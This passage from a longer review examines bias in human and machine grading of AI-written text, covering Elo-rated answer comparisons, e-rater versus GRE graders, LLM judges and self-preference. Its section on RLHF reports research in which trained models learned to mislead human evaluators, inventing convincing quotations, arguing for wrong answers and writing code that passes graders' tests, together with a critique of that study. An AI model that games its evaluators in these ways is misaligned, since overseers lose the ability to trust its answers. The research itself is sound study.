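In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted the errors themselves, so they knew which answers were wrong. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve versions each and edited the results where necessary. Some versions contained spelling or grammar errors but no false claims, while others contained false claims in good English. One answer with major factual errors recommended treating stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga. Each version came in a long form of about 100 words and a short one of about 50.

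Graders saw two answers to the same question and chose the better one or declared a tie. The 377 crowdworkers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 judged all 5,280 comparisons. Twenty experts, who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200.

Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system designed for chess. If two versions have ratings R_A and R_B, the share of comparisons that A should win, counting a tie as half a win, is

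1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. All ratings start at 1000.

| Version (long unless stated) | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
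| Spelling errors | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Grammar errors | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Crowdworkers barely penalised major falsehoods. Their ratings imply that a correct answer would beat one with three major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% under the experts' ratings. They even preferred a long answer with major errors to a short, correct one, by 58% to 42%.

Carelessness probably explains some of this, since random clicking pushes every rating towards 1000 and the crowd's ratings were all fairly close to it. But random clicking does not favour one kind of answer, and the crowd rated the long form above the short one in all six pairs of versions. The experts did too, and this preference may be partly fair, because a longer answer can contain more useful information.

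In Wu and Aji's study, GPT-4 rated answers with major factual errors above ungrammatical ones, while the experts rated the ungrammatical answers more than 200 points higher. The crowd hardly distinguished between the two. Wu and Aji's conclusion that graders treat factual errors more leniently than bad grammar therefore holds for GPT-4 but not for the experts. The experts' ratings are imprecise because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, but a gap of that size suggests that competent readers can put substance first when the errors are glaring.

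### What graders reward in newer models

The models in both experiments date from 2023 or earlier. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, used much newer open models, including Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash. They had each model rate how firmly it could defend its own answer, then showed people pairs of misleading answers without the ratings. In 78% of comparisons, people said they would be more likely to follow the answer the model had rated more defensible.

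This suggests that people find a firm answer persuasive even when it is wrong. The result does not isolate the effect of tone, because the models were told to consider coherence and reasoning as well when they rated their answers. People also had to choose between two misleading answers, so the 78% does not measure how often they would prefer a firm falsehood to the truth.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven large collections of human preferences between AI answers for features that graders reward. Their program found recurring differences between paired answers, and they estimated how each difference related to people's choices, holding length constant. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, answers with headings, lists and bold type had a win rate 19 percentage points higher.

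Graders' preference for confident answers varied by dataset. In HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with an AI assistant, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 points lower. On Reddit, definitive answers had a win rate 8 points higher. But in PRISM, where people discussed controversial topics and values, answers that asserted definite opinions had a win rate 8 points lower. Graders may like confidence on practical questions but dislike it on controversial ones.

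These figures show what graders prefer, but it is unclear how often the preference is a mistake. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, so they could not check whether a well-formatted answer won despite being wrong. A list may be easier to use than a paragraph, but preferring it would be a bias in a grader scoring an essay on its reasoning.

Some surface features seem to matter little. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found correlations close to zero between people's choices and an answer's sentiment or politeness. Graders also can't favor a feature unless the answers they compare differ in it. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), structured formatting was a relevant difference in 71% of comparisons in general chatbot-arena data, but only 20% of those in PRISM.

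The newer studies extend the concern about tone and length to layout, and show that the reward for style depends on the audience and the topic. None repeats Hosking and colleagues' comparison of the errors graders report with those that careful checking finds, so they cannot show whether graders have become better or worse at spotting errors in confidently written text.

### Is polish part of quality?

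Most rubrics reward grammar and style, so a teacher who gives a fluent essay a higher total may be following the rubric rather than showing bias.

Better prose deserves credit, but a rubric with separate criteria limits where that credit should go. Suppose a teacher scores language, argument and evidence separately, and someone corrects an essay's grammar without changing its ideas. If the language score rises by two points, that increase is deserved. If the scores for argument and evidence also rise by half a point each, that extra point is spillover from the better grammar. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, when he found that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique and character were too closely related to be independent judgements.

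Separate criteria also make surface bias easier to measure. If better writing raises the score for factual accuracy when the facts haven't changed, the increase is bias.

Wu and Aji collected ratings of this kind by asking graders to compare answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language. The experts gave correct, grammatical answers an accuracy rating of 1180, but correct answers with grammar errors only 1076. That gap means the grammatical answers would win on accuracy about 65% of the time, even though neither version contained a factual error. Short, correct answers were rated even lower, at 1040. Accuracy also affected the language ratings, since answers with major factual errors scored lower on language than correct ones although their English was sound.

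Some of this may not be a mistake, because Wu and Aji's definition of accuracy included logical consistency, and bad grammar can make reasoning hard to follow. But that does not explain the crowdworkers' ratings. Asking them about accuracy in a separate question did not make them check the facts, and they rated short, correct answers at 963 for accuracy and short answers with major errors at 955.

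Hosking and colleagues found another sign of a halo effect when they showed crowdworkers some answers that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch made these answers irrelevant, but no less accurate or consistent. Crowdworkers rightly marked them down for relevance, but also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early impression of an answer that influences their other judgements. Some workers may instead have misunderstood the task, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

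The objection therefore justifies some of the credit that polished essays receive, but the rest remains questionable. Determining how much is justified requires looking at the separate scores.

### Full marks for spelling

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* gives such a breakdown for Korean argumentative essays. Three undergraduates in Korean language and literature scored six essays by school students and 24 by four language models on 16 criteria. The model essays averaged 71.79 points out of 100, and the student essays averaged 53.44.

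| Criterion (maximum points) | Students | Language models | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling norms (10) | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Suitable register (5) | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraph structure (5) | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Sufficient evidence (5) | 1.89 | 3.94 | +2.06 |
| Depth of evidence (5) | 1.61 | 3.39 | +1.78 |
| Natural Korean phrasing (5) | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
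| Creative content (10) | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |
| Creative expression (10) | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 |

Spelling norms and register (here, avoiding colloquial language) account for 44.7% of the gap. The models received full marks in all 72 ratings of their spelling and in 70 of the 72 ratings of their register. This is a ceiling effect, where so many texts reach the top of a scale that it no longer distinguishes between them. An essay received all ten points for spelling if fewer than 1% of its words contained an error, a standard that language models routinely meet but that is difficult for children.

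Awarding these points was not in itself surface bias, because the rubric rewarded correct spelling and the models spelled correctly. But the total is not good evidence of better thinking, because language accounted for half of the points in this rubric, compared with 10 out of 45 in the official Korean framework from which the undergraduates adapted it. The weighting does not explain the whole lead, since the models also scored higher on every content criterion except creativity and stayed ahead when the researchers tried other weightings. The higher scores for evidence may reflect better evidence or a halo effect from the clean prose, and the study cannot separate the two.

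The students had the highest average for creative content and natural phrasing, and tied with the best model for creative expression. But the graders barely agreed on these three criteria. The intraclass correlation for a single grader was between 0.09 and 0.19, compared with 0.61 for the total score. On natural phrasing, one grader ranked the students below every model, and another ranked them above every model. The total score looks reliable partly because it includes criteria such as spelling, where the students' and models' essays differ widely.

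The study is small, and its design mixes surface bias with source bias. Before this round of scoring, the undergraduates had tried to identify who or what wrote another set of essays, learned the answers, and helped to write the rubric. They also guessed who or what had written each essay while they scored it. If they added the creativity criteria because the earlier AI essays had seemed dull, the student essays' lead on those criteria was partly built into the rubric.

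The gap also depends on the students. It was 24.75 points at elementary level and 8.63 at high school level, although there were only two student essays at each level. It was smaller at high school level mainly because the students' average was 21.5 points higher. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are no longer current.

### How training on approval spreads a bias

Language models may be especially good at producing whatever graders overrate, because developers train many of them on graders' preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model, while limiting how far its behaviour moves from the original.

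Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. They were interested in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but the first part of their analysis applies to any feature of an answer. Under a standard reward model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

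1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the two answers' rewards. Suppose a model writes equally accurate answers in a confident or a hedged tone, half the time each, and graders prefer the confident version in 60% of comparisons. The reward model will learn to give confident answers an extra reward of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

In the idealised form of the training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

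old probability × e^(βr),

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. With β = 1, the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 60%. With β = 5 it reaches 88%, and with β = 10 it reaches 98%. The answers are no more accurate than before, but nearly all of them now have the tone that graders slightly preferred.

For small β, any feature increases by approximately β times its covariance with the reward. A feature can therefore become more common because it usually accompanies good answers, even if graders do not care about it. It can also fail to become more common because the original model almost never produces it.

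Unlike pupils, models go through thousands of rounds of this selection, so a bias that graders apply equally to everyone can still favour AI text. If all graders slightly overrate a confident tone, and models have learned to use it constantly, the result is a differential bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that agreement checks may not stop the reward model from absorbing such a shared bias.

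Developers can avoid the problem in some subjects by rewarding results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests or a proof that a proof checker accepts, but there is no equivalent test for an essay's argument.

### Did training teach models to mislead?

Hosking and colleagues found early evidence for the loop. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar quality ratings. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

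In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared the same models before and after training. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 readers had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Another wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. The researchers distinguished between whether an answer was correct, whether people approved it, and the reward used in training.

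For the reading questions, they trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that students mostly ran a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
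|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The trained reading model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and it argued for wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' own tests. Students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so less effort does not explain their extra mistakes.

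In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious faults in the training. The program had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answers to about 87% of the reading questions. The reward model never received the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check whether it was right.

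They then repeated the reading experiment that used general chatbot preferences, with the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text. But when they put the faults back and kept the newer model, the harmful pattern did not return, even though accuracy stayed near chance, so the change of model or another of their changes must also have mattered.

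Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the experiment with human readers, and the faults in training do not invalidate the results from those readers. They approved about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers, even with the passage in front of them. The experiment is still good evidence that machine text optimised to sound right can mislead people, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such text when the model could have learned to answer correctly instead. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on users' feedback has already had this effect in commercial systems.

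The faulty version of the experiment may be more realistic for essays. A reward model scoring an essay with an invented quotation usually has no access to the book, so it too can learn only whether the quotation sounds right.

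## What biased human scores do to comparisons of human and machine judgement

Human graders may score an AI essay too low because they suspect a machine wrote it, or too high because it reads well. Researchers still use human scores to check whether a scoring program treats AI text fairly, and they often reason like this:

1. The program gives AI text higher scores than human graders do.
2. The human scores are right.
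3. So the program scores AI text too high.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it depends mainly on the second one, that the human scores are right. Someone who assumed instead that the program was right could use the same scores to conclude that graders mark AI text too low.

The first premise needs care too, because a lenient program gives everything higher scores. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) has an example from Estonia. Human graders gave students' essays an average of 13.95 points out of 27, and a GPT grader gave them 18.2. The GPT grader then gave 20 essays by GPT-4.1 an average of 26.95, with full marks for 19 of them. Suppose human graders had given those 20 essays an average of 22.7. The GPT grader's average would have been 4.25 points higher, the same gap as for the students' essays, so there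 would be no sign that it favoured AI text.

### Why quality cancels out

A simple model separates general leniency from a bias that affects only AI text:

score = quality + general severity + differential bias (for AI text only).

General severity is the amount a grader adds to or takes off every text. Because it is the same for both kinds of text, it disappears when one subtracts a grader's average score for human text from the same grader's average for AI text. Let Q be the average quality of the AI texts minus that of the human texts, and let d_H and d_M be the differential biases of the human graders and the machine. Then

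human graders' gap = Q + d_H,

machine's gap = Q + d_M,

and subtracting the first from the second gives

machine's gap − human graders' gap = d_M − d_H.

Quality also cancels out, so a researcher can calculate the difference between the two biases without knowing how good any text is. For the same reason, the researcher can't tell from the result which grader is biased. The difference would be the same if both biases were a point higher.

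The calculation needs four averages, one from each grader for each kind of text. The Estonian experiment has only three, because no person graded GPT-4.1's essays.

The same algebra applies when comparing two programs. In the study by Bevilacqua and colleagues, BERT favoured GPT's essays and XGBoost favoured human ones, which shows only that the two programs differ in their bias between GPT and human essays.

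A small difference between human and machine scores does not show that both are right. They may share a bias, or the human graders may have seen the machine's scores first. Suggested labels inflated GPT-4's F1 in this second way.

### GRE essays by ten language models

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (2024), later renamed *AI-generated Essays*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues compared human graders with e-rater, ETS's scoring engine, on 2,000 machine-written essays. The GRE is an American test for admission to postgraduate study. In its essay task, test-takers argue for a position on a general claim, such as that governments should not fund research whose consequences are unclear.

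The researchers gave ten language models two public GRE prompts, asked for about 500 words, and collected 100 essays per prompt from each model. Professional GRE graders then scored the essays from 0 to 6 under the usual rubric, without knowing that a machine had written any of them.

| Model | Human graders | e-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
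| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Bard | 4.02 | 4.71 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.85 | 4.53 | 0.68 |
| Koala | 3.79 | 4.45 | 0.66 |
| Llama 1 | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater gave every model a higher average score than the graders did. The 2024 version of the paper reports no scores for human-written essays, so these figures provide only two of the four averages. That version used 200 human-written essays from 2021 to train AI-text detectors and to compare language features.

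Earlier research gives an idea of the other two. *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2010) compared e-rater with human graders on human-written essays for 113 GRE prompts of this type. On a typical prompt, the average human and e-rater scores differed by no more than 0.05 standard deviations, or a few hundredths of a point. E-rater also agreed slightly better with a human grader (a weighted kappa of 0.76 to 0.77) than a second human did (0.74).

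This close match suggests that the human raters and e-rater used the scale in the same way, and that nearly all of the 0.65-point difference for GPT-4o is specific to its essays. It does not show that either scored the human essays correctly, because ETS builds e-rater to predict human scores, including their errors. The main uncertainty is the age of the comparison, which used essays from 2006 and 2007 and an older version of e-rater.

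Many pairs of biases would produce a difference of 0.65. Here are three, with the average score that GPT-4o's essays would deserve in each case:

| Graders' bias | e-rater's bias | Deserved score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.65 | 4.67 |
| −0.65 | 0 | 5.32 |
| +0.35 | +1.00 | 4.32 |

The graders' scores are right in the first case, and e-rater's are right in the second. In the third, both score GPT-4o's writing too high because it is polished, e-rater more so than the graders. The study's scores fit all three cases equally well.

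### A similar difference among human writers

The comparison also depends on which human writers supply the baseline. In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) found that average human and e-rater scores were almost identical for most groups of test takers, but that e-rater scored essays from mainland China much higher than graders did. The difference was more than half a point, according to *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020). Bridgeman and his colleagues found it especially puzzling because the same was not true of Taiwan. If the test takers from mainland China were the baseline, most of the extra credit e-rater gives GPT-4o, relative to human graders, would disappear.

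ETS's researchers also could not determine from the difference in average scores whether e-rater, the graders or both were at fault. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, therefore had experienced graders review essays. The reviewers found many that relied on "shell text", memorised sentences that fit almost any topic. Graders learn to treat such text neutrally and look for original ideas beyond it. E-rater was not trained to do this and "may be overscoring" these essays, according to a passage of the report quoted in TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*.

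If GPT-4o's prose is generic in a way similar to shell text, e-rater may overrate it too. But Ramineni and Williamson could attribute the overrating to shell text only because people had read the essays and found it there. They also found that graders seemed to apply conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features, so some disagreement may come from how graders and e-rater combine the evidence.

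### Are the human scores more accurate?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the human scores are more accurate than e-rater's. They argue that AI essays have almost faultless language but shallow content, and that graders notice the shallow content but e-rater does not detect it.

The graders' average for GPT-4o's essays (4.67) is closer to the truth than e-rater's (5.32) only if the average essay deserves less than the midpoint of the two, about 5.0. So the conclusion holds for GPT-4o unless graders marked its essays too low by more than about a third of a point on average.

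E-rater may well score such essays too high. In the version that Attali and colleagues tested, organisation and development made up 58% of the weight for this task. Organisation depends on the number of parts in an essay, such as an introduction and main ideas, and development depends on the number of words in each part. Grammar, usage, mechanics and style made up another 22%. None of these features measures whether an argument is sound. According to ETS's *e-rater® Scoring Engine*, the program suits tasks scored for the quality of the writing rather than the correctness of its claims.

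With three students, Perelman built a program that produces long, grammatical-looking nonsense, and he submitted 38 of its essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE. One began "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind." All 38 scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. No gold standard is needed to see that these scores are wrong, because the essays had no meaning and the GRE rubric requires a clear position with relevant reasons even for a 4.

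However, all but two of the top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words, about twice the length of the models' essays. ETS has also since changed e-rater to flag this kind of text. Perelman's experiment shows that e-rater could miss a complete absence of argument, but it did not measure how weak GPT-4o's arguments were.

The evidence that graders noticed shallow content is weaker. Zhong and colleagues did not measure depth of argument separately, so the main sign of shallowness in their study is the lower human scores, and it would be circular to use those scores to show that they are accurate. Hao, one of the paper's researchers, says in *AI-assisted Writing* (2026) that the graders scored AI essays lower because the rubric requires them to judge reasoning and evidence as well as language. That is plausible, but the rubric alone does not show that the graders followed it.

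Attali and colleagues concluded that content plays no important role in how people score such essays, because adding measures of vocabulary, their stand-in for content, barely improved e-rater's predictions of human scores. This result is a reason to test Hao's explanation, but only weak evidence against it, since vocabulary is a poor guide to an essay's argument and people who write well also tend to argue well.

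Graders could have marked GPT-4o down by a third of a point, but the rough estimates of source bias from two other studies are smaller: about 0.15 points in the label experiment on literary style and 0.13 in the admissions study. These GRE graders had also not been told to expect AI text. Repetition could have made them suspicious, since essays by the same model on the same prompt were more alike in wording than human essays were. A grader who recognised nearly all of the AI essays and took half a point off each would have lowered their average by more than a third of a point. But polished prose could have raised the essays' scores.

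Zhong and colleagues are probably right that the human average is closer than e-rater's to the true score for GPT-4o. But that does not mean that 4.67 is the correct score or that e-rater is off by 0.65. In the third row of the table of biases, the graders are closer to the true score than e-rater is, but they still score a third of a point too high.

### Where reading the essays can help

The first Llama model, released in 2023, is a clearer case. Its essays averaged 1.82 from human graders and 4.04 from e-rater. Under the GRE rubric, an essay that scores 4 takes a clear position, supports it with relevant reasons or examples, and is adequately organised. One that scores 2 largely disregards the task or has serious weaknesses in analysis or language. The graders gave 78% of Llama's essays a 2 or lower.

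Here the trained graders and e-rater disagree about whether an essay does the task at all. Someone with the rubric can read a sample and see whether each essay takes a position, gives reasons and keeps to the subject. If e-rater were right, the trained graders would have mistaken more than 100 adequate essays for seriously flawed ones, and this should be obvious to anyone who reads the sample.

Llama's essays also varied far more in length than those of the other models, a sign that it often failed to follow the instruction to write about 500 words. Given this and what e-rater measures, e-rater very likely made most of the error. For GPT-4o, the disagreement is between "competent" and "generally thoughtful, well-developed", and careful readers could differ about which description fits.

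The difference between e-rater's scores and the human scores was more than three times as large for Llama's essays as for GPT-4o's. So even if e-rater made a large error on Llama's essays, its error on GPT-4o's need not be as large.

### Can another machine settle the matter?

An LLM judge can process an essay's argument, which e-rater cannot, but it may also have a differential bias, so it can't reliably decide between e-rater and the human graders. Comparing the three sets of scores gives only two independent differences, too few to work out three biases.

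Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, found one such bias in AI models that review research papers. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that now requires a statement about AI use, and replaced only that statement. The new statements ranged from no AI use, through help with writing, to an "AI author" that had done all the work. Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews with ratings from 0 to 10.

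The table shows the average change in rating compared with a statement that the work used no AI. Jev, a decision model, gives a probability for each possible rating, and its figures use the most likely rating. The other five are language models, which were asked for a rating without a written review.

| Reviewer | Help with writing | AI research agent | AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.01 | −0.11 | −2.42 |
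| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.52 |

No reviewer significantly penalised help with writing, code or research. All six reviewers penalised the AI author, and Jev, Sonnet and Argon also penalised the research agent. The size of the penalty depended on how the researchers asked for the rating. Flash took off 4.12 points when asked only for a rating, but 0.51 when it wrote a review first.

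Each paper served as its own reference, so Leysen and colleagues did not need to know how good it was. They tested only one wording of each statement, and the AI-author statement was the only AI-use statement that did not say the authors took responsibility for the content, so it differed from the others in more than the AI's role. The lower ratings might also reflect reasonable distrust of experiments that an AI ran. Leysen and colleagues reply that the reviewers had the paper in front of them but lowered their ratings without checking the code or data.

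The model reviewers would be unreliable judges even without a label. Under the no-AI statement, the models' average ratings of the same papers ranged from 3.95 to 8.43. The rank correlations between different models' ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, so choosing another model could change which papers ranked highest.

### What counts as favouring machine text

When the text is unlabelled, LLM judges may have the opposite bias. Leysen and colleagues cite research in which LLM reviewers rated LLM-written papers above human-written ones, and other research in which LLMs preferred LLM-written descriptions of items to human-written descriptions of the same items. Such a preference is a bias only if the LLM's text was no better, so the studies need an independent measure of quality.

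This problem affects research on self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own answers. Early tests counted how often a model acting as judge chose its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may simply be right. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes three references researchers have used since those early tests: human preferences, tasks with checkable answers, and labels from models not involved in the comparison.

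When human preferences are the reference, a machine judge's measured bias is its own bias minus the graders' bias, as with e-rater. If graders mark AI text down, a fair judge will appear to favour it.

When a judge is compared only with other models, any preference for machine prose that they all share cancels out. *UDA* (2025) compared judges with one another on a set of chatbot questions and found that their ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% too low to 90% too high relative to the other judges. These figures are good evidence that models differ in self-preference, but they can't show whether LLM judges as a group overrate machine text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts "gold judgments" from the scores a judge gives its own answers, which measures the judge's bias correctly only if the gold judgments match the answers' true quality.

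Checkable answers are a better reference. The tests in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) included programming problems, where running the code can show whether it works. A judge might favour its own answers only because their wording is familiar, so the researchers compared outputs that were similarly predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable outputs, their measure of self-preference was still 1.48 for programming and 1.03 for health questions, where 1 means none. This large difference is a reason not to assume that either figure applies to essays.

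Isley and colleagues found that AI improved the quality of admissions essays, but they measured quality using an LLM's scores, weighted to match admissions officers' ratings. If the LLM favours machine prose, some of the measured improvement may come from that bias. The weighting would not necessarily correct it, because the officers could also have overrated machine prose, or marked it down because they suspected AI use.

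### Leniency that looks like favouritism

In the model so far, a grader's general severity is the same for good and bad texts. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) show in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* how much can go wrong when severity differs between the two. They studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine-learning conferences, and used word frequencies to estimate which papers and reviews had been written with an LLM's help. The table shows the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, including all four averages that the calculation needs.

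| | Human review | LLM-aided review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| LLM-aided paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Reviewers who used an LLM gave higher scores than other reviewers to every kind of paper, and the gap was 0.38 points wider for LLM-aided papers. This extra gap remained after Sharma and colleagues adjusted for the papers' subject areas, so it looks like favouritism towards machine text.

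The apparent leniency of LLM-aided reviews toward LLM-aided papers disappeared when the researchers controlled for paper quality. LLM-aided reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and more of the LLM-aided papers were weak.

A small change to the model shows why. Suppose that a grader's scores rise by b points for every point of quality. The difference between the machine's gap and the graders' gap is then

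(d_M − d_H) + (b_M − b_H) × Q.

Quality now cancels only if b_M and b_H are equal. In the table, human reviewers rated LLM-aided papers 0.97 points below human papers. If this is the true difference in quality and LLM-aided reviewers spread their ratings only 60% as widely as human reviewers, the second term is (0.6 − 1) × (−0.97), or about 0.39. That would account for all the apparent favouritism, although the real leniency may not be linear.

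Sharma and colleagues' correction depends on a good measure of a paper's quality. In peer review, almost the only evidence of quality is what reviewers and committees think, so the correction still relies largely on human judgement.

A narrower spread in e-rater's scores could partly explain why they differ from the graders' scores on Llama's essays, since it would pull the scores of very bad essays up towards the middle of the scale. It doesn't explain the difference on GPT-4o's essays well. The graders gave those essays an average of 4.67, well above the middle, so a narrower spread should have pulled e-rater's scores down.

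### Captions scored by people and by ChatGPT

In a caption-writing experiment, human and machine graders disagreed even about which group of texts was better. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to describe 20 photographs in 150 to 400 characters each. They told about half the writers that a graduate would judge their captions and the rest that ChatGPT would. ChatGPT and three graduate students then scored every caption, whichever judge the writer expected, giving it a total out of 9 for how interesting, effortful and accurate it was.

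ChatGPT gave higher scores to people who had expected a human judge than to people who had expected an AI judge (6.32 to 6.05), while the graduate students gave them lower scores (4.97 to 5.07). Both differences were statistically significant. Someone who took the human scores as the gold standard would conclude that expecting an AI judge improves people's writing and that ChatGPT got this wrong, while someone who trusted ChatGPT would conclude the opposite.

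Almog and colleagues say that there is no ground truth for the quality of a caption, and they looked for the source of the disagreement. People who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions wrote longer ones, averaging 251 characters against 229 for those who expected a human. Every extra 100 characters raised the graduate students' scores by about 1 point and ChatGPT's by about 0.5, so the 22 extra characters added about 0.22 points to the students' scores and 0.11 to ChatGPT's. Without the difference in length, the group that expected a human judge would lead by roughly 0.12 points in the students' scores and 0.38 in ChatGPT's.

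Both sets of scores favour the same group once length is held constant, as Almog and colleagues confirm in their own analysis. This does not settle which group wrote better captions. A longer caption can include more detail and show more effort, which was one of the criteria, so controlling for length may also remove some real differences in quality. Researchers have to decide how much credit length deserves, because they cannot determine this from either set of scores.

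The graduate students also gave higher scores to captions that contained pasted text, which Almog and colleagues used as a sign of outside help, including from AI. Pasted text was about twice as common among people who expected ChatGPT (20.1% of captions against 10.4%). When the researchers analysed captions with and without pasted text separately, the human scores no longer differed significantly between the groups.

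### Conclusions that need no gold standard

Some results, such as how much higher one scorer rates a set of texts than another, hold even if nobody knows what scores the texts deserve. For example, e-rater scored GPT-4o's essays about 0.65 points higher than the graders did. An exam board can use that difference to predict what would happen if e-rater replaced a grader.

It also matters for how ETS has used e-rater. *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) describes a system in which e-rater checks the human score and a difference of more than half a point counts as a discrepancy. The average difference for GPT-4o essays is above that threshold, so the system would flag many of them. A second human grader would then be called in, but this procedure settles disagreements without showing that the human scores are right.

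Biased scores can also still be used to measure the effect of a randomly assigned label. When the same grader population scores the same text under two labels, the text's quality and any bias caused by its prose cancel out of the difference between the scores. The shifts that Haverals and Martin found in both people and AI models are therefore real, whether or not Queneau's versions were better than GPT-4's. The penalties in Leysen and colleagues' experiment are real for the same reason. However, a label effect measures only the bias caused by the label, and the same grader may also overrate the text for its polish.

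A grader's bias doesn't change the ranking of AI texts if it is the same for all of them. If a grader adds 0.4 points to every AI essay, the best model still comes first. Human and e-rater scores put the ten models that Zhong and colleagues tested in the same order except for the top two. Some of the gaps between models were also similar, such as GPT-4o's lead over Koala, which was 0.88 points in the human scores and 0.87 in e-rater's.

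But the bias can't have been equal across all ten models for both graders, or the last column of the GRE table would show the same difference in every row. A ranking is more reliable when the models' scores are far enough apart that a small change in bias couldn't reverse it. GPT-4o and Gemini are too close for that. E-rater put GPT-4o ahead by 0.24 points, while the human graders put Gemini ahead by 0.11, a lead small enough to be chance with 200 essays per model. GPT-4o's lead under e-rater is too large to be chance, but it may come from the way e-rater measures organisation. GPT-4o's essays typically had about 12 distinct parts and Gemini's about 10, and e-rater gives credit for the number of parts whether or not they improve the argument.

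## How to obtain human scores that deserve more trust

Anyone who wants to know how good an AI text is, rather than how far two graders differ on it, needs scores close to what the text deserves. Researchers can reduce each of the three biases during grading. Afterwards, they can sometimes check the scores against later events or adjust them with a statistical model.

### Hiding the source or randomising it

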